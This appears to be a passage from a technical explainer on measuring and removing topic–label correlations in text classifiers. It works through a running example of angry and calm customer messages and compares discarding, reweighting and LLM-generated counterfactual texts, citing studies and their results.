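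Borah and colleagues wanted to know how much topic could help such a classifier when nobody knows in advance which topics matter. They started from simple cases. If one topic contains all the originals and another all the translations, topic predicts the label perfectly. If both topics are half originals, it is useless. If one is three-quarters originals and the other three-quarters translations, a rule based on topic is right 75% of the time. It makes no difference which topic goes with which label, so they take the larger count in each topic and call its share the topic's alignment:

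$$\text{align}(t) = \frac{\max_y n_{ty}}{n_t}$$

Here n_ty is the number of texts with topic t and label y, and n_t is the number with topic t. Averaging over topics, weighted by size, gives the topic floor:

$$\text{floor} = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N} \times \frac{\max_y n_{ty}}{n_t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \max_y n_{ty}$$

The n_t cancels, leaving the formula for purity, a standard measure of how well a set of clusters matches known classes. For the company, this formula gives the 80% calculated earlier.

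Borah and colleagues applied this to about 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of which were originals and half translations from Spanish. They ran LDA with eleven topic counts, from 2 to 500, and BERTopic, which produced 207 topics. They gave each paragraph its most probable topic and then computed the floor for each model, which ranged from 55% to 62%. The floor for LDA was highest with 10 to 30 topics, at just over 61%, and the floor for BERTopic was 62%.

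They recommend 62% as the baseline for this dataset instead of the 50% expected from guessing, because a classifier that scores 60% may have learned nothing about translation. The name comes from the "noise floor" in electronics, the level of background noise below which a signal can't be detected. Most of the BERT-like classifiers from earlier work beat the 62% baseline, with accuracies of 90% or more.

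Borah and colleagues caution that a topic that predicts the label may not influence the classifier, although BERT was able to learn the topics. After training, it identified the correct topic among BERTopic's 207 for 57% of paragraphs. They also caution that some topics may reflect real signs of translation, such as certain verb forms, because topic models group texts by their words.

They call 62% an upper bound on how well topic predicts the label, but that holds only for rules that use the single topic these models assign to a paragraph. A different set of topics could predict the label better. Scoring far above 62% doesn't rule out reliance on topic either, since a classifier can combine topic with better evidence.

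The floor can also miss dependence when one label is much more common. Suppose 100 of 500 billing messages are angry and none of 500 delivery messages are. The best guess is "calm" for both topics, so the floor is 90%, the same accuracy as a rule that ignores topic. But every angry message is about billing, and both mutual information (0.108 bits) and Cramér's V (0.33) detect this dependence.

### Masking known topic words

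When researchers already suspect particular words, they can remove those words and measure how much accuracy drops. Borah and colleagues used a program to replace the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags, then trained and tested BERT with and without the names.

| Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Names intact | Names intact | 92% |
| Names intact | Names masked | 90% |
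| Names masked | Names intact | 89% |
| Names masked | Names masked | 89% |

Names therefore explain only about three points of the classifier's accuracy. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the program that found the names caught only 42% of them in a hand-labelled test set, and German place names such as "Alpen" (the Alps) still influenced the classifier after masking. However, Spanish place names were no longer among the words that pointed most strongly to a translation, and past-tense verbs were prominent in that group. The verbs fit the task better, since translators may prefer a more formal written style.

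In a more drastic test, the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech, turning a sentence into a sequence like "adverb, verb, article, noun". They trained a smaller version of BERT on these sequences, and it still reached 78%, well above the topic floor. It is hard to see how a model could get that score from topic without seeing any words.

### How chance inflates the measures

Even if topic and label are completely unrelated, a sample will rarely have exactly the same mix of labels in every topic. Mutual information counts each accidental difference as dependence, whichever direction it goes in, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. For independent variables, the expected value is roughly

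$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

so it grows with the number of topics and shrinks with the number of texts. Cramér's V and the topic floor have the same problem. If the company assigned its 1,000 messages to equally large topics at random, it would on average get these values:

| Random topics | Messages per topic | Mutual information | Cramér's V | Topic floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
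| 2 | 500 | 0.001 bits | 0.03 | 51% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.014 bits | 0.14 | 55% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.17 bits | 0.45 | 69% |

With 200 meaningless topics, the company would find a "moderate" association and a higher topic floor than in the translation study. Chance matters much less in the translation study because it had many more texts. If BERTopic's 207 topics were unrelated to translation, the floor would be at most about 53%, so most of the gap between 50% and 62% is not due to chance.

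Both measures can be corrected for bias. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) subtracts the main part of the bias from mutual information and recommends doing so when testing for independence, especially with 200 samples or fewer. *A bias-correction for Cramér’s V and Tschuprow’s T* (Bergsma, 2013) corrects V in a similar way and finds that the correction helps most with large tables and small samples.

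A permutation test provides a baseline for any of the measures, without a special formula:

1. Compute the measure on the real table.
2. Shuffle the labels among the messages, leave the topics where they are, and compute the measure again.
3. Repeat this many times. *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests* (2011) gives 500 to 5,000 as the usual range.
4. Count how often a shuffled table scores at least as high as the real one. If this is rare, chance is an unlikely explanation.

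Shuffling breaks any link between topic and label but keeps the size of every topic and the total for each label. The average of the shuffled scores is therefore the score expected by chance in a table with the same totals. In the company's data, shuffling would usually leave between 234 and 266 angry messages about billing. The real number is 400, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

*Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026) shows why the baseline matters for smaller values. In simulations with 567 tissue cells and no real dependence, the estimate still averaged about 0.008 nats (0.012 bits). The estimate from real tissue was 0.030 nats, which is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers kept the cells' positions fixed and shuffled only their labels to see what chance would produce.

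A low p-value doesn't mean that the dependence is large. With 100,000 messages, even a split of 51% to 49% would give a very low p-value, so the company should report the measure and its baseline along with the p-value. The test also assumes that the messages are independent, which is false if a few people wrote many of them, as in the football-heavy dataset.

### Dependence in the data and reliance in the model

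All of these measures describe the dataset, and a classifier trained on it may or may not use the topic. Ravuru and Srivastava found a striking example in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds that the sentences contradicted each other were ten times as high as otherwise. Yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. (In the company's table, the odds of anger are 16 times as high for billing as for delivery.)

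Their first check for reliance is easy to adapt. The company can compare how often the classifier wrongly labels calm billing messages and calm delivery messages as angry. A higher rate for billing suggests that the classifier uses topic, but calm billing messages might just sound more irritable. Ravuru and Srivastava's test, which edits a pattern out of the text, would address this, but it only handles patterns that a program can detect with a simple rule. That excludes topics, so the company would need to rewrite its messages from one topic to another. Other measures of reliance, such as Bias@C, also use the classifier's predictions.

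Dependence in the data can still be a useful warning. Wegge and Klinger found weaker links between topic and emotion in a newer collection of self-reports than in ISEAR, and leaving a topic out of training also did less damage there. But low dependence doesn't prove that a dataset is safe, because a pretrained model may already associate a topic with the label.

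## Choosing between discarding, reweighting and generating texts

The four cells of the company's table hold 400, 100, 100 and 400 messages, and the company wants a classifier that ignores topic. It can discard messages from the large cells, give more weight to messages in the small cells, or generate new messages for the small cells.

### Balancing the 1,000 messages

To balance by discarding, the company keeps all 100 messages in each small cell and a random 100 from each large one. That leaves 400 messages, so it loses 600 real ones.

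Reweighting keeps every message but changes how much each one counts in the training loss. A message's weight is the share its cell would have if topic and label were independent, divided by the share it actually has:

$$w(t,y) = \frac{P(t)\,P(y)}{P(t,y)}$$

This gives 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 in the large cells and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 in the small ones, so an angry delivery message counts four times as much as an angry billing message. The 200 messages in the small cells now carry half of the total weight, and their quirks matter more than before. The standard formula for effective sample size measures this loss:

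$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

A weighted average over the 1,000 messages is about as precise as an ordinary average over 640 messages from a balanced dataset, if messages vary by about the same amount in every cell.

If the company generates 300 messages for each small cell, it will have 1,600 messages. That number isn't comparable with 640, because three quarters of the messages in the small cells would be machine-written, and those are weaker evidence of how customers write.

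The differences grow with the correlation:

| Messages that fit the topic rule | Left after discarding | Effective number after reweighting | Total after generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 640 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 200 | 360 | 1,800 |
| 98% | 40 | 78 | 1,960 |
| 100% | 0 | Impossible | 2,000 |

In the last row, every billing message is angry and every delivery message is calm, so two cells are empty. Discarding messages until every cell is as small as the smallest would leave none. Reweighting fails too, because an empty cell has no messages to weight. The company therefore needs another source for examples such as angry messages about parcels. A language model can generate these because it was trained on many other texts about parcels, but the company would have no real angry delivery messages to compare them with.

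### Why balanced data is a good target

Real messages won't be balanced, so it isn't obvious that a classifier should be trained on balanced data. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, give a justification based on the worst case. In their main example, a classifier predicts a patient's condition from clinical notes, and which caregiver wrote the note should be irrelevant. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the condition in one hospital and mislead the classifier in another.

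In their causal model, the text X depends on the attribute T and on X\*, which stands for everything in the text that is relevant to the label and that the attribute doesn't affect. For the company, T is the topic and X\* is how the customer expresses anger:

label → X\* → text ← topic

The label and the topic are also correlated. The joint distribution is

$$P(Y)\;P(X^*\mid Y)\;P(X\mid X^*,T)\;\tilde{P}(T\mid Y)$$

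Only the last factor can change between training and use, but it can change in any way. For the company, the probability that an angry message is about billing fell from 0.8 to 0.2 after the swap. The model also assumes that a classifier could in principle recover X\* from the text.

One member of this family is the distribution in which every topic is equally likely whatever the label. Feder and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier for this distribution also has the lowest worst-case error over the whole family. The proof has three steps:

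1. A classifier that uses only X\* has the same error rate in every distribution in the family, because P(Y) and P(X\* | Y) never change.
2. When topic and label are independent, topic adds nothing to what X\* already shows about the label. The best classifier for that distribution therefore uses only X\*.
3. Any other classifier has at least as high an error rate in the independent distribution. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad as the error rate that the best classifier has everywhere.

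In the earlier example, a classifier that used only the wording was wrong 30% of the time on every set of messages. One that predicted from the topic would be wrong 50% of the time on balanced messages and 80% of the time after the swap.

The guarantee doesn't cover changes in the overall rate of anger, because the model holds P(Y) fixed. It also fails if customers express anger differently about parcels than about bills, since X\* would then depend on topic.

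To train for the independent distribution, Feder and colleagues make a version of every text for every value of the attribute and average the loss over all of them:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(t)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here N is the number of original texts, K is the number of attribute values, and x̂ᵢ(t) is an estimate of how text i would read with attribute t, or the original text if it already has that attribute. The company would have 1,000 originals and 1,000 rewrites, with 500 messages in each cell. The angry billing cell would contain its 400 original messages and 100 rewrites of angry delivery messages. If the rewrites were perfect, the expected loss on this data would equal that in the independent distribution, because every customer's anger would appear once with each topic. Rewriting only 300 messages from each large cell gives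 the 1,600 messages in the table above, with the same balance and fewer rewrites.

Feder and colleagues warn against treating the rewrites as ordinary additional data. Rewriting an angry billing message to be about a parcel shows the classifier that the same anger can occur with a different topic, but it doesn't add a new way of expressing anger.

### Comparing the error bounds

With unlimited data, reweighting leads to the same classifier. To compare the two methods on limited data, Feder and colleagues use upper bounds on a classifier's error R⊥ in the independent distribution. The bound for reweighting comes from Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

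$$R_\perp(h) \le \hat{R}_w(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{d_\infty\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

R̂_w is the weighted training error, and d₂ and d_∞ measure how far the training distribution is from independence. The bound for augmentation is

$$R_\perp(h) \le \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} d_1(t) + \lambda$$

The first term is the error on the augmented data. The second is a margin for sampling error, which no longer depends on the correlation. The new term, d₁(t), is the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real texts with attribute t. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

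Collecting more messages shrinks the sampling terms in both bounds but leaves d₁ unchanged. Generation should therefore help most when the dataset is small and the correlation is strong. With enough data, reweighting should outperform it unless the rewrites are nearly perfect.

The bound needs the term λ because d₁ compares only the texts, not their labels. If a language model turned angry messages calm and calm messages angry while rewriting them, the collection could look perfectly realistic and still have the wrong labels. In the main text, Feder and colleagues define λ as the extra error from choosing the best classifier for the augmented data, which is zero if the rewrites are perfect. Their proof uses a different λ, the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the augmented and real distributions. If that classifier is wrong 30% of the time on both, the sum is 0.6 even with perfect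 rewrites, which makes the bound useless. Having d₁ compare texts together with their labels would fix this, because the bound then holds without λ.

The formula for d₂ also needs a correction. As printed, it gives

$$\sum_{t,y}\frac{P(t,y)^2}{P(t)\,P(y)} = 2\times\frac{0.4^2}{0.25} + 2\times\frac{0.1^2}{0.25} = 1.36$$

But the guarantees that Cortes and colleagues prove depend on the mean squared weight, which is

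$$\sum_{t,y}\frac{\big(P(t)\,P(y)\big)^2}{P(t,y)} = 0.8\times 0.625^2 + 0.2\times 2.5^2 = 1.5625$$

The printed fraction is inverted. It measures the divergence of the training distribution from the independent one, but the bound requires the divergence of the independent distribution from the training one. Two papers from reinforcement learning, which uses the same weights, confirm this. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general identity, with the target distribution in the numerator. *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the variance of the weights as this divergence minus 1, which is 0.5625 for the company.

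The two values are close here, but the gap widens as the correlation grows. If 98% of messages fit the topic rule, the printed formula gives 1.92 and the corrected one 12.76. With two equally common topics and labels, the printed value cannot exceed 2, even when a cell is empty and reweighting is impossible. The error therefore understates the case for generating texts.

Dividing 1,000 by 1.5625 gives 640, the effective sample size from before. Reweighting therefore needs about 1.56 times as many messages as perfect rewrites to reach the same precision. With the same number of messages, its margin of error is √1.5625 = 1.25 times as wide.

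Both bounds are too loose to settle the company's choice. With 1,000 messages and 95% confidence, the sampling terms add about 10 percentage points to the error for reweighting and 5.5 for augmentation, not counting any penalty for bad rewrites. Part of that gap comes from how the bounds were derived, since the reweighting terms would add 8 points even if topic and label were already independent.

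### Generating from matched examples

A language model that imitates a caregiver's writing style can also copy details that reflect the caregiver's patients. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that learned from those notes might add an invented blood pressure reading to another patient's note. Similarly, if business customers write most of the company's billing messages, a model might make every "billing" rewrite sound like a business letter.

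Their remedy is to use other information about each case, such as medications, lab results and vital signs, which the classifier doesn't need later. They assume that among patients with the same recorded information, the note a given caregiver would write is unrelated to which caregiver the patient actually had. This assumption, called strong ignorability, is hard to check because two caregivers rarely write the same note about the same patient.

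One of their methods uses matched examples. To turn an angry billing message into a delivery message, the company would:

1. find delivery messages with the same label from similar customers;
2. give them to a language model along with the original;
3. ask the model to rewrite the original in their style.

An empty cell is a problem here too, because the first step finds nothing. The company would have to use calm delivery messages as examples of the topic and tell the model to keep the anger, so the result would depend more on the wording of the prompt.

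Their other method borrows difference-in-differences from economics and needs two texts about each case. Suppose one caregiver wrote both the progress note and the discharge summary for patient A, and the goal is to estimate the summary that a second caregiver would have written. The method looks for a patient B with similar medications and lab results, the same first caregiver, and a discharge summary by the second one. It then adds the change between B's two notes to A's progress note:

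$$\hat{x}_A = x_{A,\text{progress}} + \left(x_{B,\text{discharge}} - x_{B,\text{progress}}\right)$$

The x's are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the notes. If A's progress note is represented by (2, 1), and B's notes by (3, 1) and (5, 4), then B's change is (2, 3) and the estimate for A is (4, 4). The classifier can train on these numbers directly, but nobody can read the result to check whether it makes sense. The method also assumes that A's notes would have changed as B's did. The company could use this method only if it had two comparable messages from many customers.

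### Results on clinical notes and restaurant reviews

Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of notes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from elsewhere. For finding medical conditions, difference-in-differences raised precision (the share of detections that are correct) by more than 7 percentage points over ordinary training, and recall (the share of conditions found) by more than 8. It also beat reweighting and two training methods covered in later sections, invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO. It again did best on the unfamiliar notes when the task was to divide notes into sections.

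The margin was smaller on a third task, which was to find private details left in a note after someone has removed the names and dates. F1 on unfamiliar notes was 66.9 with ordinary training, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with counterfactual augmentation.

In naive augmentation, a language model writes more examples without any matching. This method did best on notes like the training data in both of the first two tasks, but every method designed for changes in the data beat it on the unfamiliar notes. A company that tested only on familiar messages could easily pick the wrong method.

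New hospitals differ in more than who writes the notes, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing caregiver style. An experiment with short restaurant reviews comes closer. The label was whether the overall rating was good, and the attribute was whether the review mentioned food. Feder and colleagues selected reviews so that the two had a correlation of 0.72, which changed between training and testing. They rewrote reviews with GPT-4 and used a simple classifier based on word counts.

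| Method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, shifted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewriting in the style of a review with the same ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| The same, but the two reviews must differ in whether they mention food | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Naive augmentation paired reviews at random and asked GPT-4 to rewrite one in the style of the other. It did worse than no augmentation in both tests. Pairing reviews with matching ratings helps keep the label correct, and requiring the pair to differ in food mentions makes the rewrites break the correlation.

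The last method also produced the most rewrites (2,537, against 1,000 for naive augmentation and 926 for matching on ratings alone), so quantity may explain part of its lead. The test set had 755 reviews, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about three points. The 11-point gain over ordinary training is well beyond that margin, but the 5-point lead over matching on ratings alone is less certain.

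### How good the rewrites need to be

Feder and colleagues also tested deliberately degraded rewrites in a simulation. Each example was a list of numbers, some of which depended on the label and others on an attribute with eight possible values. In a perfect rewrite, the numbers that depended on the attribute moved the full distance from the average for one attribute value to the average for another. In the degraded rewrites, they moved only 20%, 30% or 40% of that distance on average, much as a language model might replace "invoice" with "parcel" but leave "charge" and "refund" in place.

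With 600 training examples, even the 20% rewrites beat ordinary training and reweighting under a strong correlation. In another run, the researchers held the correlation at about 0.74 bits of mutual information and increased the number of examples to about 2,000. The company's data would have roughly that much mutual information if 96% of its messages fitted the topic rule. The augmented classifiers levelled off, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook the 20% rewrites, as the bounds suggest it should. The best result was 84.9% accuracy, from the 30% rewrites with 1,999 examples, compared with 93.4% for a classifier given only the relevant numbers.

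These rewrites failed only by keeping too much of the old attribute. They never changed the label, but a language model can easily change it by softening a complaint. The simulation therefore supports using incomplete rewrites but provides little evidence about mislabelled ones.

### The case for simple balancing

Discarding and reweighting often work well when the smallest cell is large enough. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both with more elaborate methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy in the cell where the classifier does worst. These are the results for text:

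| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Discarding | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Reweighting | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Simple balancing gained more than 10 points on CivilComments, where the attribute was mentions of demographic groups, but barely helped on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to judge how two sentences relate, and the attribute is whether the second contains a negation word such as "never". Only 7% of the examples contain one. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that simple balancing is too drastic for such a limited correlation. Cutting all six cells to the size of the smallest leaves about 9,000 of more than 200,000 examples. The company's correlation affects every message, so in that respect it is a better candidate for simple balancing.

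Their results also favour discarding because it depends less than reweighting on early stopping and strong weight decay, two ways of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. Without either, the worst-group accuracy of the best classifiers fell by an average of 12 points across the four datasets with reweighting and by only 1.5 with discarding.

When a linear classifier can fit every training example, training without regularisation or early stopping moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin, as in Puli and colleagues' shortcut experiment. That boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, and multiplying their weights by 2.5 or 0.625 doesn't move it. Discarding can remove some of those examples and move the boundary. A large neural network can also fit all of its training data, so reweighting works best if training stops early.

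Stopping early makes reweighting behave more like discarding. If the company stops training after drawing 1,000 messages at random with replacement, with each cell equally likely, the classifier will have trained on about 92 of the 100 messages in each small cell but only about 186 of the 400 in each large one.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason to discard texts. It proves that equal cell sizes can lower the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when extreme examples are common. A larger cell is likely to contain more extreme examples, which can push the boundary into the region where the smaller cell's examples lie.

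Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying discarding first, partly because it is fast. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took 5 minutes with discarding and 33 with reweighting. But the smallest cells in their text datasets had 1,521 and 12,731 examples. The company's smallest cells have 100, so it has much less data to spare.

They also tried balancing only the labels. That wouldn't help the company, because its messages are already half angry and half calm.

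### When copying real texts beats generating new ones

A benchmark from August 2026 is less favourable to language models. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared eleven augmentation methods on seven text datasets, with 5,000 training texts from each, and EmbSMOTE was the strongest overall. EmbSMOTE takes the embedding of a text (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), moves it towards that of another text with the same label, and returns the real training text closest to the result. Because the output is always a copy of a real text, the method is similar to reweighting.

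On a dataset with 28 emotions, the most common more than 500 times as frequent as the rarest, F1 averaged across emotions was 0.18 without augmentation and 0.29 with EmbSMOTE. The standard language-model methods scored between 0.20 and 0.26, probably because a generated text can drift into another category, whereas a copy of a real text keeps its correct label. On the datasets where labels were about equally common, Inoshita's choice of method made almost no difference.

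Two of the findings are more encouraging for generation. On a dataset with 13 emotions, Inoshita varied the number of training texts and compared EmbSMOTE with CIEGAD, a method that generates texts to fit clusters in the data:

| Training texts | EmbSMOTE | CIEGAD |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 0.394 | 0.380 |
| 5,000 | 0.597 | 0.521 |

Generation was slightly ahead with 1,000 texts or fewer, but its leads were smaller than the variation between runs. For some emotions with fewer than 20 examples, EmbSMOTE and the other classical methods had little to copy and scored zero in every run, while two generation methods sometimes scored between 0.07 and 0.33.

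The language models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters. Replacing Llama 3.1 with the newer Qwen3 raised CIEGAD's score on the 28 emotions from 0.23 to 0.28, which is statistically indistinguishable from EmbSMOTE's. Today's leading models would probably score higher.

More importantly, the benchmark is about rare labels, not a correlation between topic and label. None of its methods tries to change a text's topic while keeping its label. If the company used EmbSMOTE to copy angry messages, about 80% of the copies would be about billing, and the correlation would remain. To remove it, the company would have to copy within each cell, which amounts to reweighting. The test texts also came from the same sources as the training texts, the setting where naive augmentation did best on clinical notes. The benchmark is good evidence that generated texts can have the wrong labels, but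 it doesn't show which method works best when a correlation changes.

### A rule for choosing

The size of the smallest cell is the best guide:

1. If a cell is empty or has fewer than about 20 texts, collect real texts for it. If that isn't possible, generate them.
2. If the smallest cell has thousands of texts, start by discarding, then try reweighting with early stopping. Generate only if both leave the classifier too inaccurate in its worst cell.
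3. If the smallest cell is somewhere in between, try all three and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on real texts.

The cut-offs are rough, since they come from a few datasets with different tasks. Before using any generated texts, the company should have people check a sample to confirm that the topic has changed and the label hasn't.

The methods can be combined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) pairs generated texts with balanced sampling during training. The company could generate 100 messages for each small cell instead of 300 and correct the remaining imbalance with weights of 0.75 for the large cells and 1.5 for the small ones. If the generated messages were as good as real ones, the effective sample size would be about 1,070, and only half of each small cell would be machine-written.

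With 100 messages in its small cells, the company falls under the third rule. If it compared the methods on 20 messages set aside from each cell, the accuracy in each cell would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, too wide to distinguish most methods. It can instead divide its messages into five parts and train five times, holding out a different part for testing each time, so that every real message is tested once. Each time, it has to remove the rewrites of the test messages from the training data, so that the classifier isn't tested on messages whose rewrites it was trained on.

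## Generating texts for every combination of topic and label

To bring all four cells to 400 messages, the company needs 300 angry messages about delivery and 300 calm ones about billing. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes texts, and it relied too much on a few specific words to convey the difference. If the company requests its messages the same way, its classifier might learn to rely on such words instead of on topic.

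### From quotas to finished texts

A more careful procedure has seven steps:

1. List every combination of topic and label, including the empty ones, and count the texts in each.
2. Set a quota for each cell, so that every topic ends up with the same mix of labels.
3. Write a specification for each missing text.
4. Generate a text from each specification.
5. Check the topic and the label separately.
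6. Remove duplicates.
7. Put the specification of every rejected text back in the queue, and repeat until the cells are full.

A specification for an angry delivery message might read: "A customer writes a two-sentence email. The courier left the parcel in the rain. The customer is angry and shows it through sarcasm, without swearing. Don't mention bills or payments." A model that gets 300 different specifications has to write about 300 different situations, whereas it may repeat a few stock complaints if it gets the same general request 300 times.

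Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, worked this way to build training data for classifiers that track the topic of a chatbot's answer. For each text, their software drew a mix of topics from a list of seven and wrote a short brief. GPT-5.6 Luna then wrote the text and, acting as a critic, checked it against the brief. The software revised or discarded whatever the critic rejected. Each topic appeared in 3,687 to 3,842 of the 10,000 texts, a nearly even spread. Mallagundla and Patel controlled only the topics, so the company would have to add the label to each brief.

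The checks in step 5 should be separate because a single pass or fail doesn't show what went wrong. The checking model can identify the message's topic in one request and whether the customer is angry in another. Neither request should reveal the intended answer, since the model might repeat it.

The company will probably have to generate more messages than it needs. If 90% of messages pass the topic check, 85% of those pass the label check, and 95% of the messages that pass both aren't duplicates, about 73% are usable, so getting 300 usable messages means generating about 413.

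Reusing the rejected specifications matters because the checks reject some kinds of messages more often than others. Sarcastic messages, for example, are probably more likely to fail the label check than messages in capital letters. If the company replaced each rejected message with any message that passed, the cell would end up with too many messages in capital letters and too few sarcastic ones.

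The company should check for duplicates by comparing the new messages with each other. A rewritten message will resemble its original, and that isn't a reason to remove it.

### Four ways to fill a cell

One angry billing message reads, "This is my third email about the March invoice. You charged me twice and nobody can be bothered to reply." The company could use it in four ways, the first being only as an example of the tone.

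| Method | Result | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | "Your driver marked my parcel as delivered. I was home all day and nobody came. Where is it?" | Angry, delivery |
| Change the topic, keep the label | "This is my third email about the March order. You sent it to the wrong address and nobody can be bothered to reply." | Angry, delivery |
| Add a topic, keep the label | "This is my third email about the March invoice. You charged me twice and nobody can be bothered to reply. The parcel was late too." | Angry, both topics |
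| Change the label, keep the topic | "This is my second email about the March invoice. You charged me twice, but your colleague is already arranging the refund, so there's no rush." | Calm, billing |

Writing from scratch works even for an empty cell, and it can produce situations that no real customer has described. But the way anger is expressed then comes from the model rather than from a customer. Changing the topic of an existing text keeps a real customer's way of expressing anger, which is why Feder and colleagues use this approach in their matched rewriting.

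Adding a topic is the easiest edit, but it leaves the old topic in place. That's fine for restaurant reviews, which often discuss both food and service. It works less well for the company, because a message about both an invoice and a parcel doesn't belong in either row of its table.

Rewriting a message to change its label does the most harm when it fails. If a model fails to change the topic of an angry billing message, it produces another angry billing message, which doesn't help balance the dataset but is still labelled correctly. If it fails to remove the anger, the result is an angry message labelled calm. If that happened in 10% of 300 rewrites and the label check missed them all, 30 of the 400 calm billing messages would be mislabelled.

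### Adding topics to reviews

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, compared adding topics, which they call concepts, with discarding texts and with masking words. GPT-3.5 first listed the concepts in each text, and the researchers picked frequent ones that shouldn't affect the label, such as music in film reviews. GPT-3.5 then marked which texts contained each concept in two separate runs, and the researchers kept only the results on which both runs agreed.

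The method was checked on restaurant reviews that people had already annotated. For mentions of service, GPT-3.5 matched 90.4% of the human labels, close to the 92.9% average agreement among the human annotators. Agreement between two runs of a model is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels, because the model can make the same mistake in both runs.

To measure how much a classifier favours one label when a concept is present, they defined Bias@C. For two labels, 1 and 0, it is

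$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

where Δ₁ is the accuracy on texts with label 1 that contain the concept, minus the accuracy on texts with label 1 that don't. Δ₀ is the same difference for label 0. With more than two labels, Bias@C averages the difference over all pairs of labels.

Suppose the company's classifier has these accuracies:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 90% | 75% |
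| Delivery | 70% | 95% |

With billing as the concept and angry as label 1, the classifier's Δ₁ is 20 points and its Δ₀ is −20, so its Bias@C is 40. A classifier that used only the topic would score 200. If angry and calm messages are equally common, the first classifier is right 82.5% of the time on both topics, so comparing accuracy by topic would not reveal the bias. Similarly, for the music concept in IMDB film reviews, Bias@C was 12.07, but accuracy on reviews with and without music differed by less than three points.

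Like a comparison of error rates, Bias@C can also reflect real differences between the texts. But when Zhou and colleagues removed the less common kind of label from training texts with a given concept, the score usually moved in the expected direction. For food in one set of restaurant reviews, it rose from −0.71 to 14.94.

They then tried to reduce the bias. They gave ChatGPT five examples that contained a concept and five that didn't, and asked it to add the concept to a text without changing the sentiment. In one case, it added a sentence about a small café with little choice to a disappointed review of a zoo. The new sentence is also mildly negative, so the classifier is given a complaint about food and not just the word. But the addition makes the review longer, and if most of the reviews that gain a sentence are negative, length could become a new cue.

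For the masking method, they blanked out the ten words most strongly associated with each concept. These are the Bias@C scores for DistilBERT, a small language model, on the eight review concepts that started with a score above 1:

| Concept | Original data | Discarding | Adding the concept | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | 2.11 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.88 |
| Shoes: colour | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 5.94 |
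| Shoes: style | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 | 10.29 |
| Films: acting | 3.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 4.75 |
| Films: comedy | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 | 1.08 |
| Films: music | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 | 8.28 |
| Yelp: food | 3.42 | −0.88 | 2.86 | 2.02 |
| Yelp: service | 2.44 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 1.02 |

The average absolute score fell from 4.90 to 3.43 with discarding and to 2.74 with generation. (The individual absolute scores for discarding average 3.39, not 3.43.) Generation also raised accuracy from 79.24% to 80.38% on texts that contained the concept.

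Most of generation's lead over discarding comes from the music row. Without it, the averages are nearly equal, at 2.55 and 2.78. Zhou and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores, so gaps of a point or less may be noise.

The bias for colour got worse with every method, although it was small to begin with. The bias for style stayed high throughout, possibly because style isn't a neutral topic. The words most associated with it include "stylish" and "frumpy", which are judgements about the shoes.

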